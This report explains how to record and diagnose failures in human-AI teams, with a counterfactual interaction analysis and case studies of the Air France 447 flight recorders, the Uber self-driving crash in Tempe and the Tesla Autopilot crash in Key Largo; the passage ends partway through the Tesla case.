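# Recording and diagnosing failures of human-AI teams

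## What a human-AI team failure is and what a record must capture

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to complete a task. Examples include a driver supervising a car that steers itself and a programmer who hands work to an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps. When such a team gets a bad result, someone has to find out which participant, step or interaction the failure depended on. This is called attribution, and it relies largely on what people chose to record before anything went wrong.

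*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 US National Academies report on military AI, adopts this definition and explains how a team differs from a person with a tool. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not team members because they have no interdependent capabilities. An AI system can belong to a team when its work and the person's depend on each other and it has some autonomy in doing its part. The chapter adds that a team's performance does not break down into individual performances. If that is right, an investigator could check the person and the machine separately, find little wrong with either, and miss why the task failed.

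The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertool" to "team", because talk of teammates may mislead users about what a machine can do and who is in control. The committee kept the team metaphor but said it does not make people and machines equal in capability, responsibility or authority. The choice of term seems to matter little for diagnosing failures, since the actions of a person and a supertool can also depend on each other.

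The term "human-AI team" also covers very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as how members depend on each other, who leads and how long the team lasts, and found five distinct types. In one published study, a person and an AI system use facial recognition to decide whom to let into a building. In another, two people and an AI system take reconnaissance photographs from the air. A failure rate measured in one of these teams may be a very poor guide to the rate in the other.

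### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a driver is following a navigation app to an unfamiliar address. If the app gives the right instruction in good time and the driver misses the turn, distracted by a conversation, the failure is the person's. The failure is the machine's if the driver follows the app's route to a bridge that closed last year but is still on its map.

Now suppose the instruction to turn left comes two seconds late, and this driver habitually takes the next turning without reading the street sign. The car ends up in the wrong street. A driver who read the signs would have coped with the late instruction, and the habit would have done no harm if the instruction had come on time. This is an interaction failure because the person's and the machine's behaviour together caused it, and either alone would rarely have done so.

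Engineers can look for such failures before they build a system. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) draw the person's work and the machine's as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They mark every point where one loop feeds the other and list what could go wrong there. In their invented example, an AI system recommends a landing sequence to an air traffic controller when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. The recommendation might keep changing because small changes in the input alter the output, or the controller might be unable to make sense of it in the time available. After a few such experiences, the controller may ignore the system or may accept its recommendations without understanding them. The same defect can lead to opposite human errors, and a record of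 only the machine's output would not show which one occurred.

A machine that works well can also lead to interaction failures. The interaction chapter of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while all goes well, but people come to depend on it, and results may be worse when it fails. People who mostly monitor a machine tend to lose track of the situation, and are then poorly prepared to take over. The machine's earlier reliability partly causes the person's lapse, which makes such failures harder to sort into distinct kinds.

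How often pairing people with AI goes badly depends on the task. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of the field, reports that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgements and decisions, but gain from pairing when creating content. Teams do worse partly because people trust the AI when it is wrong or distrust it when it is right.

### A counterfactual test

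To separate the three kinds of failure, an investigator needs counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had one thing been different. To state these precisely, let F(h,m) be the rate at which the team fails at a task, where h is the person's behaviour and m is the machine's. A value of 0 means the behaviour specified, for instance, by a procedure or design document, and 1 means the behaviour that actually occurred. The figures below are made up for illustration.

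| | Machine as specified (m = 0) | Machine as it was (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Person as specified (h = 0) | 1% | 3% |
| Person as they were (h = 1) | 2% | 12% |

Even when both behave as specified, the team fails 1% of the time. From there:

- The person's behaviour alone adds F(1,0) − F(0,0) = 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point.
- The machine's behaviour alone adds F(0,1) − F(0,0) = 3 − 1 = 2 points.
- The interaction adds F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0) = 12 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 8 points.

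The last term adds back the 1% baseline because subtracting both single rates removes it twice. The three contributions add up to the full 11-point rise from 1% to 12%, and most of that rise comes from the interaction.

Epidemiologists use the same expression for two hazards that act together. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies it to lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither hazard, 0.67% with asbestos exposure only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. The interaction is 2.99 percentage points, far more than either hazard added alone.

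A cruder test checks only whether the failure would have happened but for one party's behaviour, so it can count the interaction between the parties twice. In the constructed example, correcting the machine alone lowers the failure rate from 12% to 2%, a drop of 10 points, and correcting the person alone lowers it to 3%, a drop of 9. These add up to 19 points, although there are only 11 to explain, because both drops include the 8 points due to interaction. Someone defending either party could therefore blame the other and have the arithmetic right.

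People who reason this way about real teams often name only one responsible party. In *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics* (2026), annotators wrote counterfactuals for breakdowns in surgical teamwork. The largest group, about 28% of events, concerned communication, yet the annotators named an average of only 1.3 responsible actors per event. Naming one party can be reasonable, since correcting that party may be enough to prevent a failure that two parties caused, but it is weak evidence that nobody else contributed.

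The four rates also give a minimum for how many failures needed both behaviours. VanderWeele and Knol show that F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) is a lower bound on the share of cases that fail with both behaviours present but would not fail with either one alone. In the example this is 12 − 2 − 3 = 7, so at least 7 of every 12 failures with both behaviours present needed both. The bound holds only if no hidden third factor distorts the comparison.

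The arithmetic depends on two choices, one of which is the scale. The lung cancer result changes sign when measured in ratios. Smoking multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, but the two together multiplied it by 40.9, which is less than the product. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both ratios and differences, and they use differences to judge where an intervention would prevent the most cases. Someone deciding what to repair first has to make the same kind of judgment, so percentage points are the natural unit here.

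The other choice is what counts as "as specified". If a rule requires a person to watch a screen for six hours without a lapse, many failures will be counted as human, but the fault may lie with whoever wrote the rule.

### Why one log is not enough

A log is a list of time-stamped events that a system writes as it runs. The log of one failed task contains one outcome, under only one of the four combinations (h = 1 and m = 1). It doesn't contain the 12% either, because a single failure looks the same whether the team fails at that task once in eight attempts or every time.

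One remedy is to replay a recorded episode, either exactly or with one element changed. Many AI systems give varying answers to the same input, so an investigator has to repeat each version many times and count the failures. The person's part is harder to replay. A driver can't forget how the journey ended, for example, and a substitute driver may have different habits.

Experiments can be designed to produce the missing combinations. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes the equivalent in medicine, where separate groups of patients receive both treatments, only one, only the other, or neither, so that all four rates can be measured. Researchers can do something similar by injecting failures into a team's task. They can program the machine's behaviour exactly but can only influence the person's, through training, instructions or workload.

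Investigators can also pool many real incidents. The evaluation chapter of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls for a repository of unexpected behaviour for all AI systems, with routine analysis, and notes that rare failures often involve subtle interactions that nobody anticipated. But a collection of failures doesn't count the tasks that went well, so investigators can't calculate a failure rate from it. If failures are rare, comparing them with a sample of ordinary tasks can still show whether the interaction is positive or negative, though not its size in points. Incidents also differ in ways other than h and m. If tired operators work mostly at night, when the machine's cameras also perform worst, darkness may explain some of the apparent interaction.

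### Five kinds of record

Applying any of these methods requires knowing what h and m were, and in what circumstances. That takes five kinds of record, and each case in the following sections can be judged by how many of the five existed.

1. The state of the world. For the navigation app, this means where the car was, which streets were open and how heavy the traffic was.
2. The machine's inputs, internal state and outputs: the position the app received, the route it computed, and the instruction it issued and when.
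3. What the displays showed the person, including sounds. A late or garbled instruction at the speaker may have left the software on time and intact.
4. What the person did and attended to: the steering, the taps on the screen, and where the driver was looking.
5. Who held authority at each moment, that is, whether the person or the machine was in charge of the decision.

Aviation rules show why one kind of record cannot replace another. In 2018 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for international flight, adopted provisions for recording what electronic displays show the crew and which switches the crew operate. ICAO's *Manual on Flight Crew-Machine Interface Recordings (Doc 10101)* (2021) gives guidance on these provisions. A set of replacement pages for the manual, *Doc 10101 Corrigendum № 1* (2021), warns that filming the engine temperature display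 does not meet the duty to record engine temperature, because the display may freeze. A correct temperature in the data also does not prove that the crew could see it.

The same pages treat the push of a button as three separate facts, which are the press, the signal that the control system holds, and the activation of the equipment. In their example, a crew member presses a button for 200 milliseconds. The control system holds the signal for 500 milliseconds so that a recorder sampling four times a second always captures it, and the equipment switches on one second after the press. An investigator who had only the activation time would place the crew's action a second too late. If the equipment never switched on, the investigator could not tell whether the crew did nothing or gave a command that had no effect.

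A driver's attention leaves fewer traces than button presses do. Without some evidence of where the driver was looking, an investigator cannot tell whether the driver saw a warning and misjudged it or never saw it, and these two failures need quite different remedies.

Authority needs its own record because it can shift during a task. According to the National Academies' report, the operator sometimes chooses to change how much control the machine has, and sometimes the system changes it based on built-in criteria. For example, some US fighter aircraft have a system that takes over the flight controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. A handover is the moment when control passes between person and machine. The pilot may be in charge at take-off but not two seconds before impact, so the record must show who was in control at each point and which of them the specification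 required to act.

The everyday words for records don't make clear what each one covers. Developers usually decide what goes into a log, often for debugging, and it may hold only scattered parts of the second kind of record. A transcript is the time-ordered record of one AI agent's inputs, outputs, tool use and, where kept, written reasoning. It covers the second kind far more fully than a log does, but it may not show what was on the user's screen or whether the user read it. A recorder is a device or program that continuously stores what happened so that others can examine it later, and in principle it can cover all five kinds. A replay is a procedure that someone carries out using a record, so it can be no better than that record.

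### Cause and blame

Explaining a failure means finding which changes would have made it less likely. To assign blame, we must also judge who ought to have acted differently, given what each party knew, what they could do and what duties they had. In the constructed example, correcting the machine lowers the failure rate the most, which is a good reason to start there. But this does not show that the manufacturer was negligent, because the defect may have been impossible to foresee. Formal causal models of responsibility are meant to connect explanation and blame, but the two remain distinct.

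Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of an aviation safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) adds that any judicial or administrative proceedings to apportion blame must be separate from the safety investigation. This separation gives witnesses less to fear from speaking openly.

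The separation matters even more when the team includes an AI, because people seem inclined to hold the human responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found across four studies with 1,801 participants that people gave a human more responsibility for a morally serious mistake when the partner was an AI system than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves in the human's place. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considering an AI system with little agency of its own rated the human higher on causality as well as on blame. An investigator who relies on a general sense of who was responsible is therefore liable to overcount the person's failures and miss some that came from the machine or the interaction.

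## Air France 447 and what a flight recorder leaves out

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, engine speed and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores speech, radio traffic and other sounds, including alarms. Both run without any action by the crew, and researchers have since applied this idea to robots.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Its recorders let investigators follow nearly every movement of the aircraft and its controls. But they did not show exactly what the pilot flying saw on his screen, which matters a good deal for explaining what he did.

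### How the recorders work

The data recorder on flight 447 stored about 1,300 quantities, called parameters, and kept at least the last 25 hours of data. These figures come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority.

A flight data recorder samples each parameter at set intervals, so it can miss an event that starts and ends between two samples. Early in the emergency, the stall alarm sounded twice, for less than a second each time. The stall-warning data didn't capture either alarm, but the cockpit microphone picked up both. The investigators aligned the data and audio recordings to within about a tenth of a second by matching alarms that appeared in both.

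Each recorder keeps its memory in a hardened, heat-insulated module and has a beacon that sends out sound pulses underwater for at least 30 days. Search teams raised the recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres in May 2011, 23 months after the crash. Technicians dried the memory boards in an oven, replaced broken components and recovered all the parameters and the full two hours of sound. An unprotected recorder that Air France used for its own flight analysis yielded almost nothing.

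A voice recorder also overwrites its oldest sound when its memory is full. On flight 447 the recording stopped at impact, so the last two hours survived. After a less serious event, the aircraft keeps flying and the recorder may overwrite the evidence. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. The recorder had overwritten the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious it was. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, cites this case in its rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), and adds that US accident investigators listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and at least 14 more since.

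The European Union already requires 25 hours of voice recording on aircraft over 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021. ICAO set the same date and weight for commercial transport. The US requirement depends on the aircraft:

- Airliners, and other transport aircraft with 30 or more seats, need a 25-hour recorder if built from 16 May 2025.
- Aircraft over 27,000 kg with fewer seats need one if built from 2 February 2027.
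- Lighter aircraft that must carry a voice recorder need a 25-hour one if built from 2 February 2029.

The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one. A 2024 law sets a deadline of 16 May 2030 for fitting them to airliners already in service, but the FAA's rule covers only new ones, and the trade publication AIN (2026) described retrofitting as still an open question.

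### From blocked sensors to the sea

An airliner calculates its speed by comparing the pressure of the oncoming air with the pressure of the still air around it. Small forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes measure the oncoming air. The A330 has three, each feeding a separate speed calculation. Shortly after 2:10 a.m. UTC, as flight 447 cruised at 35,000 feet through high cloud near the equator, ice crystals probably clogged the probes.

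The captain had left the cockpit for a rest about eight minutes earlier. The less experienced of the two copilots was flying from the right-hand seat, and the other was monitoring from the left.

At 2:10:05 the speed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", two sets of rules for turning stick movements into movements of the aircraft. Under normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but under alternate law they only warn of one. A stall happens when the angle of attack, the wing's angle to the oncoming air, grows so large that the wing loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

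The copilot took the controls, fought a roll to the right and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed quickly. Both pilots remarked on the loss of speed readings, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which gives safe values for pitch and thrust. The monitoring pilot told the copilot several times to descend. The copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

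At 2:10:51 the stall warning began again and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling back. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three speed displays agreed again, at 185 knots. The original fault was over, but the aircraft was now stalling. It peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

When the captain returned at 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and neither copilot had mentioned the stall warning.

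Soon after the captain came into the cockpit, the stall warning stopped, although the stall had deepened. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so the system avoids false warnings by ignoring them when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, as happened in this stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the system used the sensor readings again and the warning returned, while raising the nose could stop it. A pilot guided only by the warning would have learned the opposite of the correct response, and the BEA found that at least twice the pilot flying reacted to it by pulling up.

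This reversal cannot explain how the stall began, because the alarm was sounding continuously at that point. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the alarm became intermittent. But the stopping and starting probably made it harder for the captain, who had missed the first minute and a half, to work out what was wrong.

### Testing the pilot's part

Engineers used the recordings to partly replay the flight in a computer model of the aircraft. The replay ran from just before the autopilot disconnected until 2:10:54, after which the aircraft was outside the range that test flights had covered. Without the pilot's inputs, the simulated aircraft would have rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

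The BEA also asked whether a different crew would have behaved the same way. It studied 13 other flights on which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. None left its safe range of flight, although on one the readings stayed invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on flight 447. The investigators found no sign that any of these crews applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure. In a wider set of 17 events, many crews thought the stall warning was inconsistent with their situation. Such comparisons depend on records of near misses, which aviation collects partly through voluntary reporting.

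A 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM suggests that pulling up in surprise is not unusual either. Both pilots pulled back on the stick when the autopilot disengaged, one of them as far as it would go. But they responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

Crews commonly ignored the procedure and doubted the alarm, but they rarely held the nose up for so long. Blocked probes alone rarely led to disaster. With working probes, normal law would probably have prevented the same stick movements from stalling the aircraft. The crash therefore fits the definition of an interaction failure. But thirteen flights are too few for a reliable failure rate, and many similar events may have gone unreported or been reported too vaguely to study.

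### What the recorders could not settle

The data recorder stored the speed shown on the left-hand display and on a standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand display, which was in front of the pilot flying.

To reconstruct that speed, the investigators combined the recorder data with fault messages from the memory of two guidance computers and maintenance messages the aircraft had sent by radio. They established that the right-hand probe had frozen by 2:10:05 and was clear for good by 2:10:46, and that it had thawed at least briefly in between. They drew up one version of events with the longest possible freezing and one with the shortest, but could not determine which was more likely.

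The same gap affected the flight director, a pair of crossbars on the display that show the pilot which way to steer. The bars vanished when the speeds disagreed and returned automatically when two of them matched, sometimes in a different mode. The recorder stored whether the bars were visible but not where they were. Investigators calculated their position, but for two periods totalling 14 seconds they could establish only one limit on it. During most of the long stall warning, the bars were set to a climb of 1,400 feet per minute and probably indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The BEA thought he probably tried to follow them, but there is no record of where he was looking.

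Measured against the five kinds of record set out earlier, the evidence was strong but uneven:

| Kind of record | What investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Altitude, motion, angle of attack | The ice itself, the weather radar picture |
| The machine | Autopilot status, warnings, many sensor values | A full record of the right-hand speed source |
| The displays | Left-hand and standby speeds, whether the crossbars were visible | Right-hand speed, crossbar positions, whether anyone cleared fault messages |
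| The pilots | Stick and thrust inputs, speech | Where they looked, whether they took in the stall warning |
| Authority | When the autopilot disconnected, which stick had priority | Which copilot each believed was in charge |

The last gap arose partly because the captain had only implied that the pilot flying was his deputy. The monitoring copilot had far more experience and gradually took the lead, though neither copilot said so. At 2:11:37 he took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without announcing it.

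Partial records can also mislead investigators. When the BEA prepared its *Interim Report n°2 on the accident on 1st June 2009* in November 2009, the recorders were still on the seabed, and a main source of evidence was the maintenance messages, which were written for mechanics. The report explained one message partly by supposing that the crew had selected a different display mode. The data recorder later showed that they never did.

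### Cameras and privacy

The BEA asked European and US regulators to require recording of the crossbar positions and of the main flight parameters on the right-hand display. It also asked ICAO to require a camera that films the whole instrument panel. In its report, the BEA complained that investigators had made many such recommendations over the previous ten years "without any real progress". ICAO adopted provisions on recording displays in 2018, six years after the report.

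Pilots' unions have long opposed cameras in the cockpit. They fear that footage recorded for safety will reach the press, an employer or a court, and that families may see a crew's last moments. Longer voice recordings raise a similar concern because they preserve many more hours of private conversation. Privacy was one of the main subjects in the FAA's discussion of comments on its 25-hour rule.

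The BEA responded by pairing the camera with very strict rules on who may view the images and how. The camera is also meant to record the instruments, so it can be placed where it doesn't film the pilots' faces. These points answer part of the objection, but confidentiality rules protect pilots only if courts and employers respect them.

Recording more parameters would have filled the largest gaps on flight 447 without any camera. A camera pointed at the instrument panel would still help, because a display can freeze or go blank. At 2:12:02, the pilot flying said that he had no more displays, and an image of the panel could have shown whether he had lost more than the speed readings. It would not have shown where he was looking, so it would not have done the most intrusive monitoring that pilots fear.

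### Keeping the investigation apart from blame

In keeping with ICAO's Annex 13, the BEA's report opens by stating that its investigations are not meant to apportion blame or liability, and that under European law a safety recommendation creates no presumption of blame or liability. Keeping safety investigations separate from legal ones encourages witnesses to speak and allows safety work to go ahead without waiting for a verdict. The BEA issued its first recommendations within months of the crash and its final report after three years, but the criminal case was still running after 17 years.

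A French court cleared Air France and Airbus in 2023, as Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) recounts. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Airbus (2026) announced a further appeal and said the judgment contradicted both the prosecutors' submissions and a 2019 decision by investigating judges to dismiss the case.

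The verdict is compatible with the BEA's account. Five of the six events leading to the crash in that account are things the crew did or failed to do, but the BEA traces them to factors such as training, cockpit design and poor use of earlier incidents. A court can accept that a pilot's input caused a stall and still hold that the companies should have prepared him better or given him clearer information.

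### Two ways to analyse the same crash

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts what went wrong into four levels. Delbarre's *Module 22 Facteurs humains et organisationnels*, a training course published by ICAO, lists them as unsafe acts, the conditions that make them more likely, poor supervision and organisational influences. The US Naval Safety Center's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* calls it simplistic to attribute an accident to "aircrew error", because the crew's unsafe acts are only the last in a series of failures.

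Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) starts with the controls that should have prevented the loss, which include people, software, procedures and regulators. For each control, the analyst asks what it was supposed to do, what information was available to it and why its action or inaction made sense at the time. CAST is based on an accident model by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argues that the most useful explanations include social and organisational factors and do more than assign blame.

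Applied to the BEA's findings, the two methods might give the following results:

| Finding | Place in HFACS | Explanation sought by CAST |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot flying held the nose up during the stall warning | Unsafe act: handling error | The crossbars probably told him to climb, and he may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast |
| Neither copilot called for the airspeed procedure | Unsafe act: decision error | Fault messages listed the effects of the speed problem without naming it |
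| The stall warning stopped below 60 knots | Precondition: equipment | A rule meant to prevent false alarms silenced a true one |
| The copilots had no training in manual flying at high altitude | Poor supervision: inadequate training | Regulations did not require it, and inspectors mainly checked compliance with regulations |
| Nobody acted on crews' repeated failure to use the procedure | Organisational influence | Incident reports were often vague, and the existence of a procedure made the risk look controlled |

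HFACS makes it hard to attribute an accident to the pilots alone, because an analyst who has filled in only the first level can see that the other three are empty. Its fixed categories also allow comparisons across many accidents. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2010) examined associations between the categories and whether they could be used for prediction. But for flight 447, HFACS puts the pilot's stick movements and the alarm's 60-knot limit on separate levels and doesn't show that each affected the other.

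CAST is better suited to finding that loop because it follows information and commands in both directions. It also shows that the stall warning could contribute to the confusion while working as designed. This suggests changing the equipment as well as the training, and the BEA recommended both. It asked for reviews of how the warning works at very low speeds and how the crossbars reappear. But CAST has no obvious stopping point, because an analyst can always ask why the regulator acted as it did. Two analysts may also produce accounts that are difficult to compare.

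In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton object to the official findings' focus on the crew's lack of awareness. They argue that the crew, cockpit and aircraft systems together lost awareness of the situation. This describes the crash well in one respect, since several computers had detected the speed problem but none displayed it plainly to the pilots. It is less helpful for deciding what to repair, unless the analyst also identifies which information failed to reach whom.

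The missing display record is a bigger problem for CAST than for HFACS. Using HFACS, an analyst can classify the nose-up input as a handling error from the stick data alone. CAST requires the analyst to explain why the input made sense to the pilot, which depends on what he saw. For much of the first 40 seconds, the speed on his display is known only as a range.

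## Crashes in Tempe and Key Largo with a driver supervising the car

When a car crashes while steering itself under a person's supervision, investigators ask much the same questions as they did about flight 447: what the machine was doing, what the person could see and which of them was in charge. But the law requires far less recording in cars than in airliners, so investigators depend largely on the data the manufacturer chose to store and is willing to hand over.

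An Uber test car that crashed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 recorded nearly everything, including the operator's face, and Uber gave the data to federal investigators. A Tesla that crashed in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 sent crash data to the company within minutes, but the victims' lawyers obtained it only years later, with a hacker's help.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system was following a test route at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit and killed her.

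The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives both the software's data and the cabin video, which can be set side by side:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification and response | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing detected | Looks down towards the centre console |
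| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | |
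| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; withholds braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | Disengages, at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. The software failed to predict her path because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It usually treated a newly reclassified object as stationary, and did not count a stationary object in the next lane as an obstacle. When it kept a classification long enough to estimate movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane.

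Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for them. Its test fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber had also restricted the software's use of the brakes. The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or required the deceleration to build up faster than a set rate. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber intended this delay to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, but the operator got no alert when it began.

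After that second, the software would brake at its maximum permitted force only if this would prevent the collision altogether. If braking could only make the impact less severe, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking had no such restriction, and in Volvo's later simulations it avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walk. Uber had set it to switch off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands.

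### Where the operator was looking

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

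Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators communicated with the system. They could check her account against Uber's record of everything the tablet displayed and every touch, which showed that she hadn't used it for about 19 minutes. This kind of display record was missing for flight 447.

The cabin camera did not show what the backup driver was looking at. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while a television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The streaming records can't rule this out, because they show only that the programme was playing, not that anyone was watching it. The difference hardly matters for explaining the crash, since her eyes were off the road either way.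 It matters more for blame, because an operator reading her employer's messages is in a different position from one watching television.

The video of the road suggests considerably worse visibility than NTSB investigators found when they visited the site at the same time of night as the crash. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, which seems to support Vasquez's statement that she "came out of nowhere". In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows only that Herzberg could have been visible from far away. Polk (2019), a county attorney who reviewed the case for possible charges, also thought the video was probably inaccurate and called for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would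 have seen.

The NTSB started from the road layout to work out what an attentive operator could have done. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet away and Herzberg was entering the lane next to the car's. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond, compared with about one second for Vasquez.

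### How the Board and the court divided responsibility

Either an attentive operator or better software would probably have prevented the crash. It therefore looks like an interaction failure under the counterfactual test, though the result depends on what counts as "as specified". Uber's software mostly did what Uber had designed it to do, including withholding the brakes. Judged against that design, the machine contributed almost nothing to the crash and the operator nearly everything, but the machine's contribution is large if the standard is what the factory-fitted braking could do.

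The NTSB treated the software's limitations as normal for a system under development, and asked what Uber had done to manage them. It divided its conclusions as follows:

- **Operator:** The probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her.
- **Software:** It never classified Herzberg correctly or predicted her path, and the limits on emergency braking made testing riskier. These are findings about Uber's management of risk, and the statement of probable cause doesn't list the software separately.
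- **Company:** Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against complacency all contributed. Complacency here means checking a machine too little because it rarely fails.
- **Regulators:** Arizona's transport department contributed through insufficient oversight of testing. The Board also criticised the federal car safety regulator for making developers' safety self-assessments voluntary.
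- **Pedestrian:** Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs.

The statement of probable cause lists the operator first, but only two of the report's 19 findings concern her inattention, while eleven concern Uber. All six recommendations are addressed to organisations.

Uber's cameras filmed the operators, so it had the records to spot the problem before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who looked at the footage caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. But managers seldom looked unless someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez. Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car in autumn 2017.

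Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, saw complacency in both the operator and the company. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and Uber had removed the second person when testing seemed to be going well. After the crash, Uber restored the second person and installed a camera system that chimes and alerts a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.

The criminal case dealt only with the operator. In her 2019 letter, Polk found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, as Newsday reported, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber sent her out alone. The prosecutor said that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

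This outcome fits a wider tendency to blame the nearest human, but criminal law may also help explain it. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular crime, and a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime.

### Missing crash data in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed, but the driver has to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed her and severely injured him.

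Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla, alleging among other things that the car had failed to alert McGee to the couple ahead. To test this claim, they needed to know what Autopilot had detected and how it responded. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcripts, reports that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's server within about three minutes of the crash. Tesla said during the lawsuit that it could not find the data.

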